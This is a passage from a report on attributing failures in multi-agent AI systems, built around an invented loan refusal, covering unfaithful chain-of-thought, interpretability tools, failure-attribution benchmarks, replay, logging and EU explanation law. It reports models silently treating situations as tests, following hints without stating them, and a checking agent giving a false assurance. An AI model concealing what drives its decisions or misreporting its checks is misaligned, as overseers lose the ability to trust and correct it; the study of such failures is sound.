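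This defence doesn't fit the loan run well. If an agent had to calculate whether the applicant could afford 60 monthly payments under several interest rates, most of the calculation would probably appear in its reasoning. But a summariser doesn't need to calculate anything to leave out a date, nor does a checking agent to pass a file with the date missing. These are the steps an investigator wants to understand, and nothing forces a model to write down why it took them.

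### Evidence from inside the model

A model's written reasoning can omit the cause of a decision, so some researchers look for the cause in the model's internal activity. One approach is to find a circuit, a small part of the network that seems to carry out a particular behaviour. Analysts disable or alter connections to see which ones the behaviour depends on. They have to decide, among other things, how to disable a connection, how to measure the effect on the behaviour and how many connections to keep.

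*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) tested whether these choices affect the conclusion. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections in the analysis, completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

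Two of these analyses, picked at random, would give different statements 73.2% of the time. Of the nine statements, the most common (41.1% of analyses) located the behaviour in a widely spread set of components in the model's early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) located it in a small set in the late layers. An auditor would have to treat these two statements as contradictory, even though a competent analyst could defend the methods behind each.

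The 73.2% figure greatly overstates how much analysts would disagree about where in the model the behaviour arises. The statements include the size of the circuit, and much of the variation comes from comparing large circuits with small ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and asked only whether the behaviour arose in early, middle or late layers, the answers differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for randomly chosen circuits. So the method finds something real, but analysts would still often disagree about the most basic part of the answer. Agreeing on a single way to measure damage, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced the 73.2% figure only to 59.4%.

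GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, and Mahale studied only one task. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and these failures were spread very unevenly across the ways of measuring damage. Nobody can infer the rate for a modern lending agent from this study, but it does show that a single circuit analysis isn't enough, because a reader can't tell which of the possible answers it gave.

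Mahale proposes that anyone presenting such an explanation should list the defensible analyses, run them all, and report how many agree. The loosest standard Mahale considers requires 80% of the analyses to support the same statement, and here the best-supported statement had 41%. Agreement still wouldn't be proof, since every analysis could share a mistake and, as Mahale notes in the work on steps, perfectly stable evidence can track the wrong thing.

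Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. The first receives a list of numbers representing the model's internal state at one point in a text and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have preserved much of the information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods. This confirmation is important because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward a faithful description.

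Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools of this kind help identify causes. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's response and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They already knew the answer from rerunning the other model. An edit counted as mattering if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as not mattering if the change was 15 points or less. In some trials, Opus could also consult one of three tools that read the other model's internal activity, including the one that writes descriptions.

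None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models, and also when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions instead. The tools usually picked up both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of the written descriptions contained an explicit statement that one caused the other. An investigator using such a tool might learn that the summariser's internal state contained both "old credit file" and "no date", but not whether the first had anything to do with the second.

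This test was demanding in some ways, because Opus could already read the whole transcript, so a tool had to add something to that, and because the researchers didn't let the tools alter the model's internal activity, though doing so can test causes more directly. Their target models were also smaller than the leading ones. The same kinds of tools do help auditors discover hidden behaviour that researchers have deliberately trained into a model, so discovering what a model has represented appears to be a different skill from establishing what caused its answer.

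Lindsey's December 2026 update is consistent with this. Anthropic's team now puts less effort into fully explaining how models work and more into uses that could produce results within 18 months. Translating models' internal activity into text is proving workable, and Anthropic's monitors for its deployed models build on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

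### Uses that don't require faithfulness

Many researchers treat a chain of thought as more dependable than these tests justify. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique and estimated that 21.7% rely on the written reasoning to show how the model works or that it is safe. In law and finance, 3 of 13 papers did so. Some of those uses may be harmless, because an unfaithful explanation can still be useful if someone checks what it suggests.

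If a refusal letter mentions the default, the applicant can contest the decision by showing that the default no longer exists, without knowing whether it was worth 15 points or 30. A letter meant to help people contest decisions should therefore list every fact that could have changed the outcome by itself, not just the one that some method ranks first.

Engineers looking for faults can also use an explanation as a clue. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Descriptions of its internal activity helped researchers find the training data responsible. Similarly, LIME showed that a program for sorting posts about religion relied on the word "Posting". In both cases, people could examine what the explanation pointed to, and a false lead would have wasted some of their time but harmed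 nobody.

Monitoring an agent's explanations can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. If a lending agent writes that it marked an application down because of the applicant's postcode, the bank has good reason to investigate. If the agent never mentions postcodes, the bank has learned very little about whether they affected the decision, because models often follow simple hints without mentioning them.

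The evidence gives much less support to the summariser firm's two explanations. The Shapley breakdown can't rule out the missing date as a cause, because it describes only the scoring model and would have ranked the default first if a different comparison group had been used. The checking agent's assurance that the file was up to date conflicts with the record, which contains no date. An unchecked explanation shouldn't determine which supplier pays or whether the officer keeps their job.

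### Testing the explanation of one decision

An arbitrator could still accept an explanation as evidence of what caused the refusal if it passed a test on this particular run. The planted-hint experiments and Karvonen and colleagues' edits suggest how to design one:

1. Write down the explanation as a prediction that could turn out false, before running anything. For example: "If the summary had kept the file's date, the bank would have granted the loan."
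2. Restore the original conditions from the records, including the exact inputs, instructions, model versions and settings.
3. Run the system many times without changing anything, and count the refusals.
4. Run it as many times again with only the named fact changed.
5. Make a few other edits of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as adding the branch's address to the summary.

The last step is included because language models sometimes give different output after almost any rewording. Karvonen and colleagues found stories whose main character changed from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits, and left such cases out of their evaluation. If adding the branch's address reduced refusals as much as adding the date did, the date itself wouldn't explain the reduction.

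Suppose the loan system behaves as in the invented example from the discussion of responsible steps, and the bank runs it 100 times from the undated summary. The checking agent catches the problem in 20 runs, and the system refuses the loan in the other 80. In 100 runs with the date restored, it refuses the loan in 10. At most 10 of the 80 refusals would therefore have happened anyway, so at least 70 depended on the missing date. If the disputed refusal is typical of the 80, the arbitrator can put the probability that the missing date made the difference at 87.5% or more.

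Suppose instead that restoring the date had reduced refusals only from 80 to 70. Then at least 10 of the 80 refusals would have depended on the date, and at most 30, because only 30 of the runs with a date ended in a loan. The probability that this applicant's refusal depended on the date would be between 12.5% and 37.5%, so the explanation would more likely be wrong than right, even though dates make a difference on average. Reruns alone can't narrow that range, because they don't show which refusals would have become loans if the date had been there.

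Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1 to $2 for each investigation of this kind, which involved 5 to 15 edits with repeated runs for each. Testing a whole lending system would cost more, but probably still much less than a legal dispute. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict which edits would change the models' own behaviour, and the predictions improved even on types of prompt that weren't used in training. Such predictions could help an investigator choose which edits to try first, but anyone who can run the system can check them by making the edits. Training models to explain their behaviour in open-ended terms had mixed results.

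A test of this kind can show that the refusal depended on a particular factor, but it can't rule out other factors. The short credit history and the default would both pass, since removing either one brings the score below the cut-off. The retrieval firm and the summariser firm could each offer an explanation that passes, and the arbitrator would still need the bank's rule for choosing between them.

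## Whether the responsible step can be found from a log

Rerunning the loan system can test a suspected step, but an investigator first has to suspect one. The system has only seven steps, so an investigator could test them all. But the failed runs in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) averaged 66 steps, so rerunning from each step a hundred times would take 6,600 runs to explain one failure. Investigators therefore usually start by reading the log or having a language model read it.

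### What a reader can find

The standard test is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. Their experts labelled 184 failed runs from 127 systems of agents. A language model reads the log of each run and names the agent and the step responsible. Zhang and colleagues tried giving the model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Even a perfect reader would have disagreed with some labels, because the experts were unsure about many of them.

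Many of the logs also lacked necessary evidence because they recorded each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 runs, a developer couldn't reliably identify the responsible step from such a log. In April 2026 they published 220 failed runs with full records, including every step's inputs. They let a language model search each record freely, then hid parts of the record.

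| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the steps' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither the description nor the inputs | 54% | 17% |

A log of outputs from the loan run would contain the dated credit file, the undated summary and the checking agent's "pass". But a reader couldn't tell whether the checking agent had received the file or only the summary. It overlooked an old date if it had the file, and accepted an undated summary if it didn't.

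The models in the table were also given the correct answer to the task. Without it, step accuracy on the full records fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. The loan investigator has something like the correct answer, because the credit bureau has confirmed that the default no longer exists.

### Current scores

Newer models read logs much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five commercial models on part of Who&When. The short logs average nine steps and the long ones average 29.

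| Model | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

In 2025, the corresponding figures were 25.5% and 8.8%. But the ranking of the models means little. The exact percentages fit a sample of 63 short and 28 long logs, so the best and worst models on the long logs differ by only four runs.

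Small open models may also contain more information about the responsible step than their answers show. Asked in three ways, Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14% of the short logs. A simple classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on the model's internal activity picked the right step in 48%. Some of the classifier's accuracy could come from learning where in a log the labelled step tends to be, which would not help with a system whose failures tend to occur elsewhere.

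Specialised procedures improve accuracy by a few points. For example, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0% step accuracy for its best combination, which filters out irrelevant parts of the log before a model reads it. This is 8.1 points more than the same method without the filter.

Scores are higher when researchers inserted the error themselves. For *Who&When Pro*, published in July 2026, researchers replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and then inserted one error. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which they knew which step introduced the error. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) used one procedure on both natural and inserted errors. The procedure found the right step in 54.0% of the short natural logs, 31.0% of the long natural logs, and 57% to 81% of the logs with inserted errors, depending on the system.

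Inserted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. In 636 of 811 runs in one group, the altered step was the only entry that didn't match its progress note, because the coordinating agent's notes still contained the original instruction. Guo and colleagues removed these notes before testing because a program could have found most of the errors by looking for the mismatch. A bank's own failures don't contain this clue, so the scores on natural failures are a better guide to what the bank can expect.

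Some researchers also give credit for near misses. *DeFA*, for example, counts answers within one or three steps of the label. This is reasonable if an engineer will read the surrounding steps anyway. In the loan dispute, though, an error of one step moves the blame from the retrieval firm to the summariser firm.

### Why the right step is hard to spot

An error usually appears in many steps after the one that introduced it. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a team of agents has to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returns Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeat the mistake through to the final answer. These steps all contain a false statement, but only the first of these agents misread a correct result.

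To find the responsible step, an investigator needs to know whether each agent used earlier results properly, as well as which results it used. When Guo and colleagues gave their model only a map of which step used which result, accuracy rose slightly on three sets of logs and fell slightly on the fourth. It rose by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points on each set when the model also checked whether each agent had used its source properly. In the loan run, this check would flag the summariser, which received a dated file and dropped the date. It would probably also flag the checking agent, which accepted a summary it couldn't check, so the investigator would still have to choose between them.

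These flags are also much less reliable on natural failures. In one group of runs with inserted errors, 59.5% of the decisions that the check flagged as newly faulty matched the labelled step, compared with 11.9% on Who&When.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of confusion, loops in which agents keep repeating an action without making progress. Each repetition looks like a mistake, but the one that matters may be the vague instruction that started the loop. The paper's method traces loops separately from errors that pass from step to step. It improved on the previous best step accuracy by 4.4 points on the short logs and 3.45 on the long ones. The method finishes by asking a model whether correcting each suspect step would have saved the run, but it doesn't run the corrected version,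 so the answer is still the model's judgment from reading the log.

Readers can also be biased towards one kind of cause. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined failures in which the software that carries a model's command to a tool may have altered the command. People attributed 56 of 102 failures to this software. A language model reading the logs blamed the agent's model in 97 of the 102, so it must have been wrong in at least 51. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, weaker models showed the opposite bias, tending to blame a badly designed task for failures that were the agent's fault.

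The best results in *Verifying the Verifiers* came from a model that could run code and tests as well as read. Its agreement with human judgements was 0.833, compared with 0.929 between humans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it only had to classify the type of error, which is easier than identifying the step responsible.

### Failures without a decisive step

Some failed runs contain no responsible step to find. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents serving simulated airline and shop customers. They knew which database changes each request required. For each failed run, they looked for the agent's earliest change after which the required changes could no longer produce the right result. They found such a change in 66 of 596 failures. In the rest, the agent had given up or handed the customer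 to a human while the task could still be completed.

When a failed run has no confirmed decisive step, researchers who need a label usually pick the step where the agent gave up, which is near the end. As a result, a rule that always named the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time in their tests, without reading the log. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance.

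Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose subtracting the accuracy of the best such rule from a method's score:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule that uses only position

If always naming the last step is right 80% of the time, a method that reads the log and is right 82% of the time improves on that rule by two percentage points. In the study's own tests, the methods did no better than the rule on runs where the agent gave up, though several published methods kept a clear advantage over it on other data. In the loan run, the rule would pick the tool call that sent the refusal, although nobody suspects that step of being responsible.

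All these tests also use runs already known to have failed. When Naagarajan and Streif had a language model judge whether runs had failed, it classified 99% of them as failures, including nearly all the successful ones. A bank that has its logs read before anyone complains would therefore have a harder problem than the one these tests measure.

### Replaying a run

An investigator can test a step by changing it and seeing what happens, instead of trusting a reader of the log. In Shah's method for finding the point of commitment, the investigator keeps the earlier steps fixed, has the model make one decision again, lets the run continue and compares the outcomes. This requires a saved copy of exactly what the model received at that step, including its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all earlier messages.

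More reruns make the comparison more precise. Suppose the investigator reruns the loan decision from the check 20 times and gets 16 refusals. The true refusal rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. With 80 refusals in 100 reruns, the range narrows to 71% to 87%.

An investigator can have the model choose again, or can instead impose a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier messages or substitute another model. If a retrieval tool returns the same outdated file every time, replacing its result is the useful variation.

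Shah tested the method only on small artificial systems with known causes and simulated tools. Evidence from more realistic systems is mixed. When Chen and colleagues let their model check its suspicions by rerunning part of the system, step accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%. One likely reason is that the reruns were short. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) report in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the reruns covered only three steps after the change.

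Canale and Soulis used replay to grade the readers. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents pay refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. They then selected 62 failures that the agents kept repeating. A model read each failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers restored the run to that point, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They also did this with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score was

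repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The placebo matters because an agent sometimes succeeds on another attempt without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs from random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Anyone who treated each success as proof of a correct diagnosis would have accepted many wrong diagnoses.

In one run, the agent failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Seven models proposed a better email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one in five under the placebo, for a repair score of 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, at step 42. The agent then failed all five attempts, compared with three successes in five when left alone from that step, for a score of −60.

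Across all 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points and the lowest scored 32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. When GPT-6 Luna was asked a second time, it gave the same step only 74% of the time, so an arbitrator who asks a model twice could get two different answers.

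Repairs at the step that the other models chose most often scored 48.1 points on average, compared with 30.5 at other steps. But GPT-6 Astra, whose choices matched the other models' most often, came only eighth at repair, despite choosing the most popular step in 87% of cases. In a second test, some of the models received runs as they unfolded, with no indication of which would fail, and could replace one irreversible action. Without hindsight, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the failing runs fell from 45.2 to 30.6. Three other models' scores changed by amounts that could have been due to chance, and one of the three scored slightly higher.

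As Canale and Soulis acknowledge, the step where a repair works need not be the earliest cause of the failure.

### Why a replay can mislead

A replay is evidence about the original run only if it starts from the same conditions, which are harder to restore than they seem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored 24 states of a simulated system whose tools sometimes fail at random. Digests of the saved and restored states matched, but 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 diverged when tools failed 20% of the time.

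The restored runs differed from the original because they used different random numbers, which made different tool calls fail. A program typically takes its random numbers from a long fixed sequence, and the saved states didn't include the program's position in it. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position as well, all 24 runs matched the original at both failure rates.

Two common checks would have missed the problem. Five copies restored from the same state matched each other every time, because they all started from the same wrong position. The final results also matched the original in all 24 cases, because the program repeated any call that failed. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change an agent's behaviour.

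Differences between the replay and the original run could mislead an investigator at the bank. Suppose the retrieval tool requests a current file from the credit bureau and uses the stored copy only when the request times out. If the request timed out in the original run but not in the replay, the replay would retrieve a current file and approve the loan. The investigator might then conclude that the retrieval tool had worked properly.

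Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported measurement of how often restored runs match the originals for any of the replay methods they examined. Canale and Soulis check that every recorded result recurs exactly before they change anything, but their simulated office has no random failures. A bank would have to replay some runs unchanged and publish how often they match the originals.

Language models add randomness of their own. Many have a setting called temperature, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Mahale cites a 2025 experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which sent one request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to differ at the 103rd.

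The differences came from rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits will calculate 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000 if it adds from the left, but as 1,010 if it adds the two 4s first. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Occasionally this changes which word scores highest. With software that keeps the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But a different chip or software version can still change the result, so a replay a year later may not match even if the bank has kept the same model.

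A single replay with a different outcome proves very little, because outcomes can vary even when nothing is changed. An investigator can still use replay by running many unchanged replays, measuring how much the results vary, and disregarding any effect smaller than that.

An investigator can also miss faults inside a step. If software alters a command between the model and the tool, making the model choose again may not reveal the change. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, choosing again led to success in 12 of the 67 cases where software had altered the command, and in 29 of the 53 where it hadn't. An investigator who took success as a sign of a software fault would usually have been wrong.

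Finally, some steps aren't safe to repeat. Replaying step 7 of the loan run would send the applicant another refusal, so the bank needs a simulated letter-sending tool, and the result is only as reliable as the simulation.

### What a log has to contain

From these difficulties, Mahale derived twelve requirements for a log. They fall into three levels, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | What an investigator can do | What the log must add |
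|---|---|---|
| Reconstructable | Put the steps behind one decision in order | Each step's run, position and source; its type; its inputs and outputs; a fixed rule for scoring the outcome that doesn't rely on a model |
| Replayable | Change one step while holding later chance events as they were | The origin of every random choice; the probabilities the model chose from; the exact model, software and hardware; which tools are safe to repeat; the outside data each tool read, and when |
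| Contestable | Defend the finding against an opponent | Storage for as long as the system's technical documents; a shared identifier across firms and a list of who holds what; the direction of each effect, and how often no figure could be calculated |

Mahale thinks most monitoring software already reaches the first level. An investigator can start to establish causes at the second level, which includes both the requirement that a bank can't add later and the most expensive one.

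The system's designers have to decide from the start how it will generate random numbers. The bank could calculate each one from the run's identifier, the step's position and the attempt number. The summariser would then get the same random numbers in a replay, even if the investigator had added a date to its input. If the steps instead took their numbers from a shared sequence, a longer summary would use more of them and every later step would get different ones. Once the original run is over, nobody can recover numbers that the system didn't record. The outside data may be just as hard to recover, since the credit bureau's file will have changed.

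The probabilities take the most resources to record, but they matter because even a small edit to the input changes the model's probabilities for the next word. Suppose the probabilities were originally 50% for "the", 30% for "a" and 20% for "this", and the random number was 0.55. The model chose "a", which covers the range from 0.5 to 0.8. After the edit, the probabilities are 60%, 25% and 15%, so "the" covers everything up to 0.6 and the model chooses it with the same random number.

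Averaged over all random numbers, reusing the original number keeps the original word 85% of the time. An investigator who has both sets of probabilities can use a better method that keeps it 90% of the time, the most that the probabilities allow. The difference is small with three possible words, but a language model may choose among 100,000. For one moderate size of edit, Mahale calculates that the better method keeps the original word 82% of the time, however large the vocabulary. In the worst case, reusing the random number alone kept it only 0.4% of the time. The replayed summary would then differ from the original mostly by chance, which would make the effect of the date harder to see.

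Storing every probability for a 500-word summary would take 100 megabytes, at 100,000 probabilities per word and two bytes each. For a million applications, step 3 alone would need 100 terabytes, compared with 70 gigabytes for the text of all seven records. Mahale allows a condensed version and accepts that a bank could omit the probabilities altogether, though the margins of error would then be wider.

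Most of the other requirements add only a few fields to the log. The space needed for inputs, outputs and outside data grows in proportion to the number of runs. The shared identifier is a small addition, but a bank can't introduce it alone if the retrieval firm and the summariser firm keep their own logs. A bank that rents a language model may also be unable to get the random numbers or the probabilities from the company that runs it. The bank can then only compare averages over many replays.

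Nobody had tried to meet the specification when Mahale published it, and the cost estimates come from reasoning, not measurement. Mahale also points out that such a log makes it possible to attribute a decision but doesn't guarantee a correct attribution.

### Whether ordinary monitoring is enough

A bank could avoid much of this expense if its existing monitoring software identified the right steps. This software commonly shows how long each step took, how much text it produced and whether it was the final action. Mahale registered an experiment to test whether these measures identify the right steps, but didn't run it.

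Mahale plans to rank the steps of each decision twice, once by a monitoring signal and once by the effect of changing the step while later randomness stays fixed. Mahale predicts that the correlation between the rankings will be below 0.5, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The main prediction is that monitoring favours recent steps and steps that produce a lot of text, even among steps with equal effects. Mahale also expects some decisions to have a dominant cause that the monitoring ranks as negligible. Step 5 of the loan run could be an example, because the checking agent's entire output was the word "pass".

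If the correlation is high, investigators of that system could use ordinary monitoring to choose which steps to replay, and there would be less reason to keep more expensive records; if it is low, they would be choosing the wrong steps by relying on monitoring. Either result would apply only to systems like the one tested, since a lending system and a customer-service agent may fail in different ways. Until somebody runs the experiment, a bank that uses its monitoring to identify a suspect step can't know how much more accurate this is than guessing.

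## Whether the law requires an explanation or a record

Detailed logs cost money, and many banks will keep them only if the law requires it. Suppose the bank in the loan case is in the EU. Some of the relevant rules did not yet apply in March 2026, the date of the sample record in step 5, so suppose also that the bank refuses the same loan in the same way in early December 2026. The applicant can then claim an explanation under more than one law, but the EU requirement to log what systems like the bank's do will not apply for another year.

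### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists many of these by use, including systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk advises that the Act has no separate category for agents, so the ordinary rules for AI systems cover them.

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the definitions, which also cover systems that a firm builds for its own use. A bank that assembled the seven steps itself is therefore probably both provider and deployer. The retrieval firm and the summariser firm are suppliers,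 and Article 25 requires them to agree in writing with the bank on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply.

*Article 86*, which the AI Act Service Desk publishes as amended, contains the right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision affects a person legally or in a similarly significant way, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

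The bank might reply, "Software calculated a risk score of 70 from your credit file, and a credit officer confirmed the refusal. The main factors were a default and a short credit history." This reply is true and describes the role of the system and the main elements of the decision, but it leaves out the age of the file, the missing date and the check that failed.

Whether such a letter is "meaningful" depends on the purpose of the right to an explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations to let people challenge decisions effectively. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry, calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or going to court. If courts agree, the bank may also have to state where its facts came from and how old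 they were, since an applicant can't properly challenge a fact without knowing its source.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it's not yet clear whom it helps. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Under the same regulation, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in service on that date only if their design later changes significantly. Every system in use today went into service before then. Read literally, the exemption would leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to for its first sixteen months, which can't have been the purpose of letting it start in 2026. A court could avoid this result by reading the exemption as covering only the postponed duties, but the bank's lawyers could argue for the literal reading.

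The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant it. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because data protection law already contains an equivalent one.

### When a score is a decision

That equivalent right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Both depend on what counts as the decision. If the decision is the officer's confirmation at step 6, a human made it and neither provision applies in this way.

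The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only produced scores and the lenders made the decisions.

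The Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all applications for consumer loans. The Court of Justice reasoned that people could otherwise be left without an explanation. The agency could refuse to give one because it had not made the decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it generally didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

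The ruling lets a court treat one step of a longer process as the decision when that step in practice settles the outcome, even if a different organisation takes the last step. If the bank in the loan case bought its score of 70 from a credit bureau, the score could count as the bureau's decision, and the bureau would then have to explain it.

The bank uses its own model, though, so *SCHUFA* doesn't cover the case directly, and the GDPR right depends on whether the officer had a real part in the decision. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires more than token involvement, by a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. Nine seconds with an undated summary seems too little to meet that standard. If a court finds that the officer did decide, the GDPR right no longer applies, but Article 86 becomes relevant because it also covers human decisions based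 on an AI system's output, so the bank gains less than it might expect from involving an officer.

### What the explanation must contain

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the automated process qualifies.

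So giving the applicant a complete log of the loan run wouldn't satisfy the right to an explanation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about them would have changed the result. This is the kind of counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A statement such as "Without the default, your score would have been 30 and we would have granted the loan" would probably be enough.

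However, the words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful, not just plausible, and hint experiments suggest that a language model's own account often isn't faithful. To check the bank's explanation, a court would need the inputs and the model version, and perhaps a rerun, so enforcing the right to an explanation requires a record. If the bank objects that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see.

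Two other rulings give people access to some of the records themselves. In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde and CRIF* (C-487/21, 2023), the court held that people who request a copy of their data are entitled to a faithful reproduction of all of it, including extracts from documents or whole documents where they need them to understand the data. The applicant could use this right to obtain the stored credit file and the summary. Comparing the two would show that the file was old and that the date disappeared at step 3, which is more than any explanation of the score would reveal.

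The other case, *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), concerned a Finnish bank's logs of which employees had looked at a customer's data. The customer, who also worked there, was entitled to know when they had looked at it and for what purpose. He was entitled to their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and even then the court had to weigh the employees' interests. In the loan case, the applicant could probably find out when someone opened the file but not who the officer was.

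The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, adds a third source of explanations for consumer loans. When automated processing plays a part in the credit assessment, people have a right to an explanation, to state their view and to have the decision reviewed. Lenders must also document the information they base the assessment on. Of the EU's rules on explanation, this one comes closest to requiring a record as well. But a lender could comply by keeping the undated summary, and the directive doesn't specifically require it to keep each agent's inputs.

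### What the logging duty leaves open

*Article 12* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it once it is on the market, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The purposes do not include establishing why the system reached a particular decision about a particular person.

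The Act also does not list what a lending system has to log. The AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that it gives no "specific guidance on what concrete data should be recorded". The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. A similar list for lending would have included the date the credit file was retrieved and the officer's name.

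A bank could therefore log the start of the run, the score, the refusal and any software errors, and argue that it had complied. Those entries would help it notice scores drifting upwards over several months, but wouldn't show that the checking agent had received a summary without a date. The twelve requirements Mahale derived for tracing causes go far beyond those in the article.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* objects to ordinary logs for a different reason. It argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and AI, such as unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercises, and that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss these breakdowns. In step 6, for example, the entry "Officer: confirmed" is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the officer saw the credit file or had any practical way to ask for it.

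The EU originally planned to apply the logging duty from August 2026. In the Official Journal of the European Union, it says it delayed the duty because technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. The postponed chapter didn't include the right to an explanation, so, as Mahale points out, that right began to apply sixteen months before the duty to keep the logs that could support it.

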